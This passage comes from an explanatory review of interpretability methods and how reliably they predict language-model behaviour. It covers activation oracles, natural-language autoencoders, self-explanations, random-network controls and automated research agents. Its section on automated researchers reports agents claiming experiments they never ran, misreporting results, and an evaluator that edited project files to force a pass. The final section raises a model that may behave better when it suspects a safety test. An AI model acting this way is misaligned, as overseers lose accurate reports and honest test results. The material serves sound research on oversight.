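where |*h*| is the length of *h* as a vector. This makes the added part as long as *h* whatever the size of *v*, so the same oracle can read activations from different layers.

The researchers train the oracle on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the instructions a model was following, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones the activations belong to. In all three, they know the right answer from the text. They hope the oracle also learns to report things that the text does not contain, and to some extent it does. On one of Cywiński and colleagues' tests, it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool.

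However, the oracle often guesses wrong, and it isn't trained to say when it is unsure. The wording of the question also matters. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al. (2026) found that simple rewordings changed the scores of their own oracles by up to 10%. They also warn that an oracle can use the question as a cue to invent an answer. In the CHIVE experiments, the predictor selects part of the conversation and writes the question itself.

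Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the second tool, the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which needs no question. It has two parts, both based on copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. The idea is that a text which allows a good reconstruction must contain much of the information in the activation. The researchers measure this as

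fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²)

where *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser by giving higher rewards for closer reconstructions. The reward doesn't depend on whether the text is readable or true, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first train both parts on ordinary summaries of texts, which gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

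The resulting descriptions are partly accurate and partly made up. After Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who grabs a carrot, its NLA described a verse that would end with "rabbit". The same description quoted a line about a white jacket that is not in the prompt. To test whether the rabbit was part of the model's plan, the researchers replaced it with a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The NLA's claims about a text's general theme are true more often than its claims about details, and claims that recur at several nearby tokens are also more likely to be true.

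In the CHIVE experiments, the predictor chooses up to 32 tokens per call and receives the NLA's description of the activation at each one. The third tool, an SAE, works the same way but returns the labels of the 15 most active features at each token. Five calls return up to 160 descriptions from the NLA or 2,400 labels from the SAE.

No predictor may edit the prompt or alter the activations. A predictor that edited the prompt would be running the experiment whose result it has to predict, and one that altered the activations could come close to doing so. This rule excludes steering and most other interventions.

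### No improvement from any tool

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma with predictors from two other companies. The table shows the AUROC on the 1,294 claims.

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

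The tools left Opus and GPT-5.5 roughly where they were. Gemini did significantly worse with the NLA and the SAE.

The researchers then looked for settings under which the tools would help. They allowed Opus 2, 5 or 10 calls per claim, and 16, 32 or 64 tokens per call for the NLA and the SAE. The AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004 relative to the baseline, and no change was statistically significant. In case Opus was choosing the wrong tokens, they gave it the NLA's description of every token in the shorter conversations, but this didn't help. They also rewrote the instructions by hand, and let Claude Fable 5 optimise the instructions and settings for each tool overnight, but neither helped.

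The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and for all 4,433 Gemma claims without the filters. It also held when Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing before answering. The baseline was higher in that test, at 0.87, probably because the written reasoning gives the predictor more information. To check whether this higher baseline had left the tools too little room to improve on it, the researchers looked only at claims that the baseline predictor had given a probability between 25% and 75%. The baseline fell to 0.78, and the tools still didn't beat it.

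The predictors gave probabilities, but the paper reports only accuracy and AUROC, with no Brier score or other measure of calibration. A calibration measure would have been useful because some of the paper's other figures suggest that the NLA biased the predictions.

### Towards "no effect"

Opus did use the tools' output. The table shows how often a tool changed Opus's answer from true to false or the reverse, and how often the new answer was that the edit has no effect.

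| Tool | Edit matters: answers changed | Of these, to "no effect" | Edit doesn't matter: answers changed | Of these, to "no effect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 11% | 67% | 9% | 63% |
| NLA | 16% | 82% | 10% | 84% |
| SAE | 13% | 76% | 8% | 71% |

With the NLA, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit matters and rose from 74% to 81% on claims where it doesn't. These changes largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell by about 2 points. The figures imply that Opus called about 51% of the claims true without the tool and about 42% with it, when 53% were true. AUROC can miss this bias towards calling claims false.

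This is probably because the tools' output almost never includes what the predictor needs to know, which is whether the claimed link between one feature of the prompt and one behaviour exists. The output usually mentions the feature and the behaviour, but the predictor can already see them in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues had a judge model search the NLA descriptions that Opus had requested for explicit statements that the edited feature causes the behaviour. The judge found one for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). When it searched the descriptions of every token in the conversation, the figure rose only to 1.2%.

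Weaker hints were more common. Another judge, which didn't know which claims were true, found some support for the link in 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. These hints alone predicted the right answer with an AUROC of 0.60. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by 0.001, so they appear to contain little that a careful reader doesn't already know.

A few cases from earlier runs, which the scores above don't include, show how this works in practice. In one, a user asked Gemma for the best small model to build a chatbot, and it recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. The edit added that the chatbot must respond in natural language. With only the transcript, the predictor gave a 50% probability that this would change the recommendation. It then found no sign in the NLA's descriptions that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from models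 that can't, and lowered the probability to 25%. The edit had no effect. This counts as a success for the NLA, but the NLA usually moves predictions towards "no effect".

The NLA was more clearly useful in the `randomNum` case. According to Karvonen and colleagues' summary of the study, the NLA described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max". This helped the predictor see that the parameter names were causing the behaviour.

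In another case, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on Twitch, a live-streaming site. Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from its only appearance in the prompt, as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and the behaviour disappeared when the agent changed that default. The predictor had noticed the default and at first gave a 56% probability that changing it would matter. But xQc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions were about listing famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and lowered its probability to 32%.

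### How far the result extends

The same kinds of tool have sometimes helped in the auditing games, where an auditor can look for something in the tool's output that didn't come from the conversation. If an oracle mentions gold and nobody has talked about gold, gold may be the secret. CHIVE's causes are mostly parts of the prompt, so they don't stand out in the tool's output.

Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons to be cautious about their result. Most of the behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake or a strange choice in a story. A model may represent more sophisticated behaviours, such as deceiving a grader, more distinctly, which would make them easier for a tool to detect. All three tools read activations, but the causal link may be visible only in the weights or in the connections between components. Or the link may be in the activations, and better tools or better instructions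 would reveal it.

Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach, because some edits may have effects that nobody can foresee without trying them. An AUROC of 0.81 could be close to the limit or far below it, so the researchers compare each tool with the baseline rather than with a perfect score.

The way the claims were made may also favour the baseline. A language model that reads transcripts flagged the behaviours and proposed all the edits, so the questions leave out any cause that such a model wouldn't suggest. The results with GPT-5.5 and Gemini make it unlikely that the baseline did well only because Claude models wrote the questions. But all three predictors read text in much the same way, and an interpretability tool would be most useful for finding causes that all three would miss.

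Success on this test would have no direct use, since anyone who can run the model can try the edit. The researchers chose such questions because they can check the answers. Safety teams use these tools on questions whose answers they can't check, such as whether a model privately suspected that it was in a test. Failure on the checkable questions suggests, but doesn't prove, that the tools also fail on the others.

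### Suggesting a cause and testing one

Some researchers instead argue that these tools don't have to be right every time if their purpose is to suggest explanations, which researchers can then test by other methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make this case for NLAs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. When the researchers ran the NLA on one such conversation, its descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the prompt's first plausible clue, the word "vodka". They suspected that the model had learned to guess users' native languages from training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. They searched the data and found such examples. They argue that nobody would have thought to ask an activation oracle the right question.

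Karvonen and colleagues tested how much the NLA had contributed in this case and three others from the same paper. They described each behaviour without its cause to two Claude models trained before the NLA paper came out, and asked for their five best guesses at the cause, ten times each. A judge then checked whether the guesses included the cause.

| Behaviour and cause | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: first three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: first three |
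|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in the wrong language, because of badly translated training data | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignores a calculator's wrong result, because it has already worked out the answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Completes a rhyme, because it chose the rhyming word before starting the line | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Keeps repeating a wrong answer that its own reasoning contradicts, because it has memorised that answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

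The models usually guessed the cause without any tools. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could find a roughly correct explanation for nearly any odd behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, coming up with explanations is easy, and the hard part is working out which one is right. CHIVE's claims test how well models can do this, and the tools didn't improve their results.

This test is much smaller than the main one. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, and it is hard to describe a behaviour without hinting at an explanation you believe. Before the NLA paper, researchers had also reported that Claude plans its rhymes, so the training data for at least one of the older models may have included that finding. A list of three guesses that includes the right one is less useful than a tool that points to one cause early on, if the tool is usually right. The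 researchers accept that tools can suggest useful ideas in other work, such as scanning thousands of conversations for something unusual or looking for a planted behaviour.

### A model's account of itself

Asking the model why it did something is much easier than reading its activations. The 28 volunteers in Hong and Roth's experiment gained little from such explanations, but AI predictors can gain more. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. In a typical pair, a model reads a short description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Five language models then predict what it will say about another real patient who differs in at most two respects. The researchers measure the improvement as

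normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes 10 of the 30 points of error, a normalised gain of 33%. The explanations helped for all 18 models, with normalised gains between 11% and 37%, or about 4 to 11 points of accuracy. The average gain across models was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

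Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors into a wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation was that it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

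Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain, which had been 30% to 36%, fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Around nine-tenths of the benefit therefore did not depend on the model explaining itself. Hong and Roth had found something similar when they showed a predictor one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's behaviour. Mayne and colleagues take the remaining tenth as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

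Self-explanations did worse on CHIVE's claims. Five language models predicted the effects of edits no better when they were given the explanation that Qwen3-8B or the much larger Qwen3.5-397B gave for its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the tasks. A patient's description contains only a few facts, and the explanation can identify which ones mattered. CHIVE selects behaviours because they are unexpected, which probably favours cases where the obvious reason is wrong. For example, when Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14, it picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first on the list, all 30 times. Its written reasoning described the show as a big hit, but when the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it only 4 times in 30.

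A similar contrast appears in work by Hase and Potts (2026), who trained models to make their written reasoning more faithful. Karvonen and colleagues report that the method gained 35 points when the researchers had planted a hint in the prompt, but only 2 points on a more general set of questions.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, is more sceptical still. It argues that self-explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection, and that a model may give a coherent but misleading reason that is made up or tailored to please the user. It also objects to how researchers test explanations, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single run can't show whether an explanation was faithful. Mayne and colleagues had checked how much this matters by running two models repeatedly and calculating the gain for a predictor who always knew each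 model's most likely answer. The gain would have been 78% for one model and 91% for the other, compared with the 36% and 35% they measured, so randomness accounts for only part of the failure.

### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE to produce training data. They showed a model a claim about an edit to a prompt it had already answered, and trained it to say whether the edit would change its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Claude Opus had investigated Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3.5-397B had investigated itself, so the larger model's improvement can't come from copying a stronger model.

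Both models became much better at predicting the effects of edits in investigations they hadn't seen. Their AUROC came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's score from reading the same transcripts. On the full, unfiltered set of claims, they were slightly better than Opus, by 0.015 and 0.033. The improvement came mostly from claims with vague causes. On the filtered claims, tens of thousands of examples of a model's behaviour made the predictions about as good as those of a strong reader that had no such examples, which gives a hint about the unknown limit on scores.

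The training carried over to a different kind of question. The researchers added a hint to the prompt, such as a professor's opinion on an exam question or the user's own view of a personal dispute. They asked the model whether its answer would change without the hint. The table shows how often it answered yes before and after training. A model that predicted perfectly would always answer yes when the hint had changed its answer and never when it hadn't.

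| Model and type of hint | Hint had changed the answer | Hint had made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, personal disputes | 100% → 82% | 100% → 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | 99% → 83% | 99% → 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, personal disputes | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam questions | 19% → 45% | 1% → 1% |

Before training, the smaller model almost always output "yes" and the larger one "no". After training, the larger model still rarely output "yes", even when the hint had changed its answer. Its AUROC was much better than its yes-or-no outputs suggest, so it had learned to rank the cases but not what threshold to use for "yes".

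The researchers also trained both models to write full explanations of their own behaviour, but the results were weaker. The new explanations were specific and confidently worded but often wrong, and they misled the strongest predictors while helping the weakest.

A model could learn to predict its own behaviour from many examples, as an outsider would, or it could have privileged access, meaning information about its internal state that no outsider has. To tell these apart, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, and then did the equivalent with claims about Llama. Each model predicted the other just as well as the other predicted itself, whereas privileged access should have made each model the better predictor of itself.

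Earlier studies of planted hints disagree about whether models have privileged access. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Binder and colleagues (2024) found none with one pair of models. *Training language models to explain their own computations* (2026) did find it, with the same pair that the CHIVE study used. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why their own result differs. The effect may be fragile, or it may need more training data when the questions are so varied, because a model has to learn how the target usually behaves before any advantage from self-knowledge could appear.

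## Where the errors come from

Before anyone can use an interpretability result to make predictions, a researcher has to take a measurement, infer a mechanism from it, and decide what to report. Errors can enter at each stage, and a check that catches one kind of error often misses the others.

### Convincing findings in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Activity in parts of the fish's brain appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some places matched the emotions by chance.

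*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing interpretability methods in a similar way, by running them on networks with random weights. Such a network is untrained, so it can't have learned a mechanism. Yet the paper cites studies in which probes, SAEs and circuit-finding methods all produced plausible explanations of random networks.

In one of the paper's own experiments, researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using BERT's activations on 1,000 sentences. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing. The researchers then gave BERT new random weights 100 times and trained probes on each version. The probe on the real BERT was not significantly better than the probes on the random versions at any layer.

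A probe can classify reviews using a random network's activations because the network still gives different words different activations. The probe can learn which words tend to appear in bad reviews, even if the network computes nothing about sentiment. A probe's accuracy on BERT is therefore no reason to expect that deleting the probe's direction would change how BERT handles reviews. Someone who saw only the comparison with guessing might conclude that BERT works out the sentiment of a review, and so predict such a change.

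The paper turns this comparison into a formal test. If a researcher applies the same method to *B* random networks, then

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (*B* + 1)

If 30 of 100 random networks match the real one, *p* is 31/101, or about 0.31, and the finding is unconvincing. If none match, *p* is about 0.01. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them match, because 1/21 is about 0.048.

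Some findings pass the test but become less impressive. When the researchers probed BERT for parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. They also trained probes to predict the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Before any layer had processed them, the model's stored representations of the words explained about 45% of the variation in location. When the researchers kept these representations but randomised the layers, a probe on the last layer still explained 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better, so they add information about location, but most of the information the probe uses is already in the word representations.

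### Instruments that fail on known answers

A positive control is a case where the effect is known to be present. If an instrument can't detect the effect there, a negative result elsewhere isn't evidence that the effect is absent. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measurements from research on how four language models refuse requests and represent moral questions. All six looked like findings until a check of this general kind showed they weren't.

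One measurement was meant to show whether a model's refusal direction lies among its moral directions. It gives the share of a direction, from 0 to 1, that falls inside a three-dimensional "moral" space. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson measured known moral directions that were not used to build the space. In OLMo-3, one of the four models, these directions scored only 0.40 to 0.47 at the position just before the answer, below the 0.557 needed to exceed 95% of random directions. The measurement couldn't reliably distinguish moral directions from random ones at that position, so a low score for the refusal direction would not have shown that refusal is separate from morality.

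The cause was that the activations vary in very few dimensions there. The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions are in use:

participation ratio = (Σ*λ*)² / Σ*λ*²

Each *λ* is the variance along one principal direction. If the variance is equal along *n* directions and zero along the rest, the ratio is *n*. The ratio was 14.7 for OLMo-3, so a random direction typically has an overlap of about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 with a three-dimensional space. If the variance were spread equally over 1,000 directions, the overlap would be about 0.05, and a real moral direction would be easy to recognise.

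Another measurement divided OLMo-3's refusal signal into contributions from its components. The ratio of their sum to the whole signal should have been 1, but it was 3.05. The error passed an automatic check that only required a ratio of at least 0.90. The calculation had left out a step in which OLMo-3 rescales the output of each block of components before adding it to the running total. With this step included, the ratio was 0.9999, and the share of the signal credited to the layers without attention rose from 0.23 to 0.384. A researcher who used the original figures to predict which components matter most for refusal would have underestimated those layers. The check now also rejects ratios above 1.10.

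All six cases come from one research programme, and each occurred in only one or two of the four models, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

### Several explanations for the same evidence

A correct measurement can still lead to a wrong prediction if more than one explanation fits it. An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network. Its input *X* is 0 or 1. Two internal units, *A* and *B*, each copy the input, and the output *Y* is 1 if either of them is 1:

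*A* = *X*,  *B* = *X*,  *Y* = *A* or *B*

The output therefore always equals the input. To find out which unit is responsible, researchers often keep a proposed circuit, set everything else to 0, and check whether the network still gives the same output. *A* alone passes this test, as do *B* alone and the two together. A researcher who tests only *A* may report that it is responsible and wrongly predict that the network will fail without it.

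The three explanations agree about the unaltered network and disagree about what happens when someone intervenes:

| Explanation | Output for *X* = 1 | *X* = 1, *A* switched off | *X* = 0, *A* forced to 1 | *X* = 0, *B* forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* does the work | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| *B* does the work | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What the network does | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

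More data of the original kind would not help, because *A* and *B* would remain exactly tied. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. It rules out the correct answer, which has two units, and doesn't distinguish between the other two, which are equally simple. Forcing each unit to 1 does identify the correct answer. The interventions to try are obvious in this example, but finding them in a large network is an unsolved problem.

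Statisticians call a question identifiable if the evidence, in principle, allows only one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations of neural networks are identifiable by the field's own standards. According to the dead-salmon paper's summary, they searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, and many remained even when they required circuits to reproduce the behaviour and contain nothing unnecessary.

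Larger networks have duplicate pathways too. Researchers have disabled components of language models that seemed important and seen no change in behaviour because other components compensated.

Published studies can conflict for a related reason. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a network. A third paper found that each was partly right, but that their methods gave results that could not be compared directly. Someone who read only one of the two papers would have had no warning that its predictions might fail.

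The remedy depends on the method. Many different probes can fit the same activations, so researchers can restrict the choice, for example to very simple probes. When a network has several sufficient pathways, as in the example above, restricting the explanations doesn't help, and researchers need a wider range of interventions. If they can't distinguish between the remaining explanations, they should report all of them.

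### Hindsight, chosen examples and missing results

Researchers can also mislead themselves or their readers after a sound experiment. Hindsight may have affected the reaction to emergent misalignment, which surprised the researchers in the survey with decoys but seemed predictable to some people who had already seen the paper. The two groups were different people, so comparing them doesn't measure how much hindsight changed anyone's opinion.

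The effect of choosing examples is easier to measure. On one AuditBench model, SAE features raised the AI auditor's successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, but white-box tools made little difference overall. A paper about that model alone could have made SAEs look like a major advance in auditing.

Unreported failures have a similar effect. Suppose a researcher tests 15 false hypotheses, each with a 5% risk of passing by chance. The probability that at least one passes is

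1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 0.54

If a researcher runs several tests and publishes only the one that passed, readers see a result that looks significant but is useless for prediction. Lan and colleagues point out that many negative results and failed replications are in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where most researchers will never find them. They propose a shared platform where people could attach such results to published studies and revise them later.

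Reblitz-Richardson kept a fuller record, registering the analyses in advance and dating every later change. With 11 pairs of requests, the conclusion was that refusal relies on features outside the model's moral directions. With 23 pairs and a fairer comparison, the conclusion changed: the moral directions account for part of the effect. Another test then replaced that conclusion too. A paper that reported only the last conclusion would have made the findings look much more certain than they were.

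### Automated researchers

AI agents can now run interpretability experiments from a short instruction, but they make some errors that a human researcher would be unlikely to make by accident. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about work at the University of Chicago, described agents that claimed to have removed components and measured the effect, although their code showed no such experiment. In another case, an agent "validated" a circuit only by checking whether a component was on a list.

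Tan's group built an agent called MechEvalAgent to catch such errors. It reads a project's plan, report and code, runs the code, and tries to reproduce the results and extend them to new cases. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested it on 30 projects in *The Story is Not the Science*. AI agents replicated published research in ten of the projects and investigated open questions in another ten. Human researchers produced the other ten.

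One AI agent tried to replicate a well-known study of how a language model completes a sentence with the right name. The circuit it found retained −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, meaning that the circuit on its own made the wrong name slightly more likely than the right one. The agent still reported that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the published conclusion from its training data. If so, the error resembles hindsight, because the agent knew the expected result before it ran any experiments.

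Another agent claimed to have found a circuit that handles unanswerable questions. Removing the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components, which contradicted the claim. A third agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72, so misreporting an experiment doesn't always make the result look better.

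Human researchers' projects also had problems. One published project lacked the code for two of its reported experiments, and another included a notebook file that would not open. Across all 30 projects, over 90% failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of whether the plan, code and claims agreed. These totals overstate how serious the problems were, because they include missing software packages and errors that an agent fixed in its next step, and because a project failed a check if any one of three automated runs marked it as a failure. It is more worrying that about 23% of the projects drew conclusions without sufficient justification.

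Human reviewers, who spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project, identified 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. Its judgements agreed with the humans' more than 80% of the time. When it could not run code, agreement fell to about 45%, so reading a report and its code is a poor substitute for running the experiment.

The reviewers were three of the paper's own authors, and each project had only one reviewer, so this is not an independent test. The evaluator also makes some of the errors it is supposed to catch. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, against its instructions. It also missed 20 problems that humans found, including a single-task score that an agent had presented as the average over several tasks. In his talk, Tan admitted that his group does not know how to evaluate the evaluator.

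### Which check catches which error

| Check | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the method on random networks or shuffled labels | A finding that requires no learned mechanism | A wrong choice between two explanations that both fit the trained network |
| Positive control | An instrument that can't detect what it is looking for | A wrong inference from a good measurement |
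| Several kinds of intervention | An explanation that fits only the unaltered network | A backup pathway that none of the interventions affects |
| Register the prediction before the test data exist | Hindsight and thresholds chosen to suit the result | A faulty instrument that produces both the prediction and the result |
| Test on held-out models | A pattern peculiar to the models studied | A difference between these models and much larger ones |
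| Uncertainty interval | A result that rests on too few cases | An error that affects every case in the same way |
| Run the code again | Missing experiments and figures that don't reproduce | A badly designed experiment that runs correctly |

Controls with random directions would have prevented at least one false conclusion in Reblitz-Richardson's programme. An early experiment pushed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along a "harm" direction, which reversed 23% of its decisions to comply or refuse. This seemed to show that the model uses the direction to decide. A later experiment also tested 20 random directions of the same size. This time the harm direction reversed no decisions, but some of the random directions reversed more than half of the decisions on which the model had been nearly undecided. A reversal is therefore weak evidence that a direction has anything to do with harm.

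Uncertainty intervals are useful only if researchers calculate them properly. In another experiment, Reblitz-Richardson inserted exculpatory reasoning into GPT-OSS-20B's answers to seven harmful requests, and the model still refused all seven. Bootstrapping, a standard method that repeatedly resamples the data, gave an interval of zero width, as if it were certain that such reasoning never works, because every resample of seven refusals is also seven refusals. The rule of three, a quick alternative for zero events in *n* trials, puts the upper limit on the rate at which the reasoning works at about 3/*n*, which here is 3/7, or 43%.

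Even that interval would not have been enough, because the model was refusing these requests so firmly that weak arguments could hardly have changed the outcome. When Reblitz-Richardson used stronger arguments, the model complied with 6 of 10 requests, and with 5 of 10 in a repeat of the experiment. Someone relying on the first experiment would have predicted that the model would comply with close to none.

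Most of these checks take little computing power. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests shuffling the labels or randomly rotating a layer's activations, neither of which requires retraining the network. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the same defence of tools that describe activations in words, so the checks become necessary when someone uses such a description to predict behaviour.

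### Predict, intervene, validate

*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, ICML 2026) combines several of these checks into one procedure. Its example is a proposed mechanism in Elman networks, a simple type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. The mechanism involves dimensions of the network that stay the same whatever the input.

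1. **Predict.** The researcher derives a prediction from the mechanism that could turn out to be false, and registers the exact rule for making it before generating the test data. Bugaud tested the rule on 300 new networks, where it had an AUROC of 0.97. At the threshold set in advance, 97.8% of the networks that it flagged were true cases, and it flagged 92.0% of all true cases. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed to meet their registered thresholds.
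2. **Intervene.** The researcher alters the weights or holds activations at a fixed value, and checks whether a larger change has a larger effect. Controls test whether something other than the mechanism could be responsible. All 393 of Bugaud's interventions on the proposed mechanism caused the expected failure.
3. **Validate.** The researcher tests whether the claim still holds under conditions unlike the original ones, without readjusting any settings. Bugaud did this at 12.5 times the original scale, and the claim held in all 160 cases.

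These results are unusually strong. If the cases are independent, 160 successes in 160 cases imply a failure rate of at most about 2%, by the rule of three. The 13 rejections are also reassuring because they show that the procedure doesn't approve every hypothesis, and reporting them lets readers see how many ideas failed.

Hierarchical heads helped to predict which of Li and colleagues' bracket-labelling networks would follow the nesting rule, but disrupting attention made some of the networks with these heads follow it more. Prediction and intervention therefore need separate steps, because the claim that the heads predict rule-following would pass the prediction step even though the claim that they produce it would fail the intervention step.

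Bugaud's procedure is hardest to apply to large language models, where people most want reliable predictions. Small networks take little compute to train, so a researcher can easily make 300 new ones. A company with a single large language model could test a claim on many new prompts, but that would not show whether the claim holds for the next model it trains.

### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

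Lee and colleagues set out more general criteria, which apply to a single model as well as to hundreds. A claim is falsifiable if a test or intervention could in principle prove it wrong. To make a falsifiable claim about a feature, researchers need a stable unit to intervene on, a definite expected effect, and a standard for success set beforehand. Lee and colleagues argue that many current claims don't meet these criteria because changing a feature affects several behaviours at once, or has different effects on similar inputs.

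A claim is reproducible if the same method finds the same mechanism in further runs and on somewhat different inputs. Reproducibility guards against noise and accidental results, but it doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation. In a translation example, a neuron that activates for male doctors could represent doctors or men, and both readings can be reproducible.

Predictivity is meant to close this gap. A claim is predictive if it specifies what should happen in conditions researchers have not yet examined, such as a sentence about a female doctor, for which the two readings of the neuron imply different results. Lee and colleagues want researchers to use such claims to write test questions for failures nobody has seen yet. For example, if a model's representations of gender and profession overlap, a researcher could predict translation errors before finding one. But the researcher has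 to say which measure of overlap should predict the errors, because different measures can imply different failures.

### Do the checks improve predictions?

Most of the evidence shows that checks expose false findings, not that they improve predictions. Comparing probes with random networks removed an apparent finding about sentiment, but nobody tested whether the findings that survived predicted behaviour better. Running the code helps an AI evaluator find faults in research, but Bai and colleagues did not measure whether projects with fewer faults produce more accurate forecasts.

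The most direct evidence that predictions can be improved comes from causal tests. Huang and colleagues' predictions improved on three of five tasks when they moved a probe to directions that interventions had linked to the answer, but Campos and colleagues found a smaller gain on one larger model and no consistent gain on another. Checking labels more strictly may also help. Jørgensen and Hansen's carefully matched features steered Gemma much more reliably than earlier SAE results had suggested, though part of the gain came from keeping only the best features.

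Testing a rule on held-out models gives a more realistic estimate of its accuracy but doesn't make it more accurate. For example, the rule about hierarchical heads did worse on held-out networks with a new combination of settings than on held-out networks chosen at random, so a researcher who had tested it only on the random ones would have trusted it too much. Uncertainty intervals also help researchers judge how far to trust a prediction without improving the prediction itself.

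Registering predictions in advance has been proposed as a way to improve forecasts, but it has not yet been shown to do so. Psychology and other social sciences adopted the practice after many published findings failed to replicate, and registration clearly makes it harder to change a hypothesis to fit the result. But in interpretability, the maze team wrote down its expectations and was still slow to notice evidence against one of them. Bugaud's 13 rejected hypotheses show that registered thresholds can be hard to meet. To find out whether they improve predictions, researchers would have to test whether claims that passed such a procedure hold up better on new models than similar claims that never went through one.

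## How much weight an interpretability claim in a safety report can bear

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. Some cards also make claims about what happened inside the model during those tests. According to Karvonen and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, the company frequently uses the kinds of tool that failed to improve predictions in their CHIVE experiments. People outside the company can't repeat the analysis because they don't have the model's weights, so they have to judge each claim by the tool behind it, the experiments that support it and the doubts the company admits.

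### A model that suspected a test

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, often wrote during safety tests that it seemed to be in a test. This is a problem because the model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an attempt to find out how much of the model's good behaviour depended on this suspicion.

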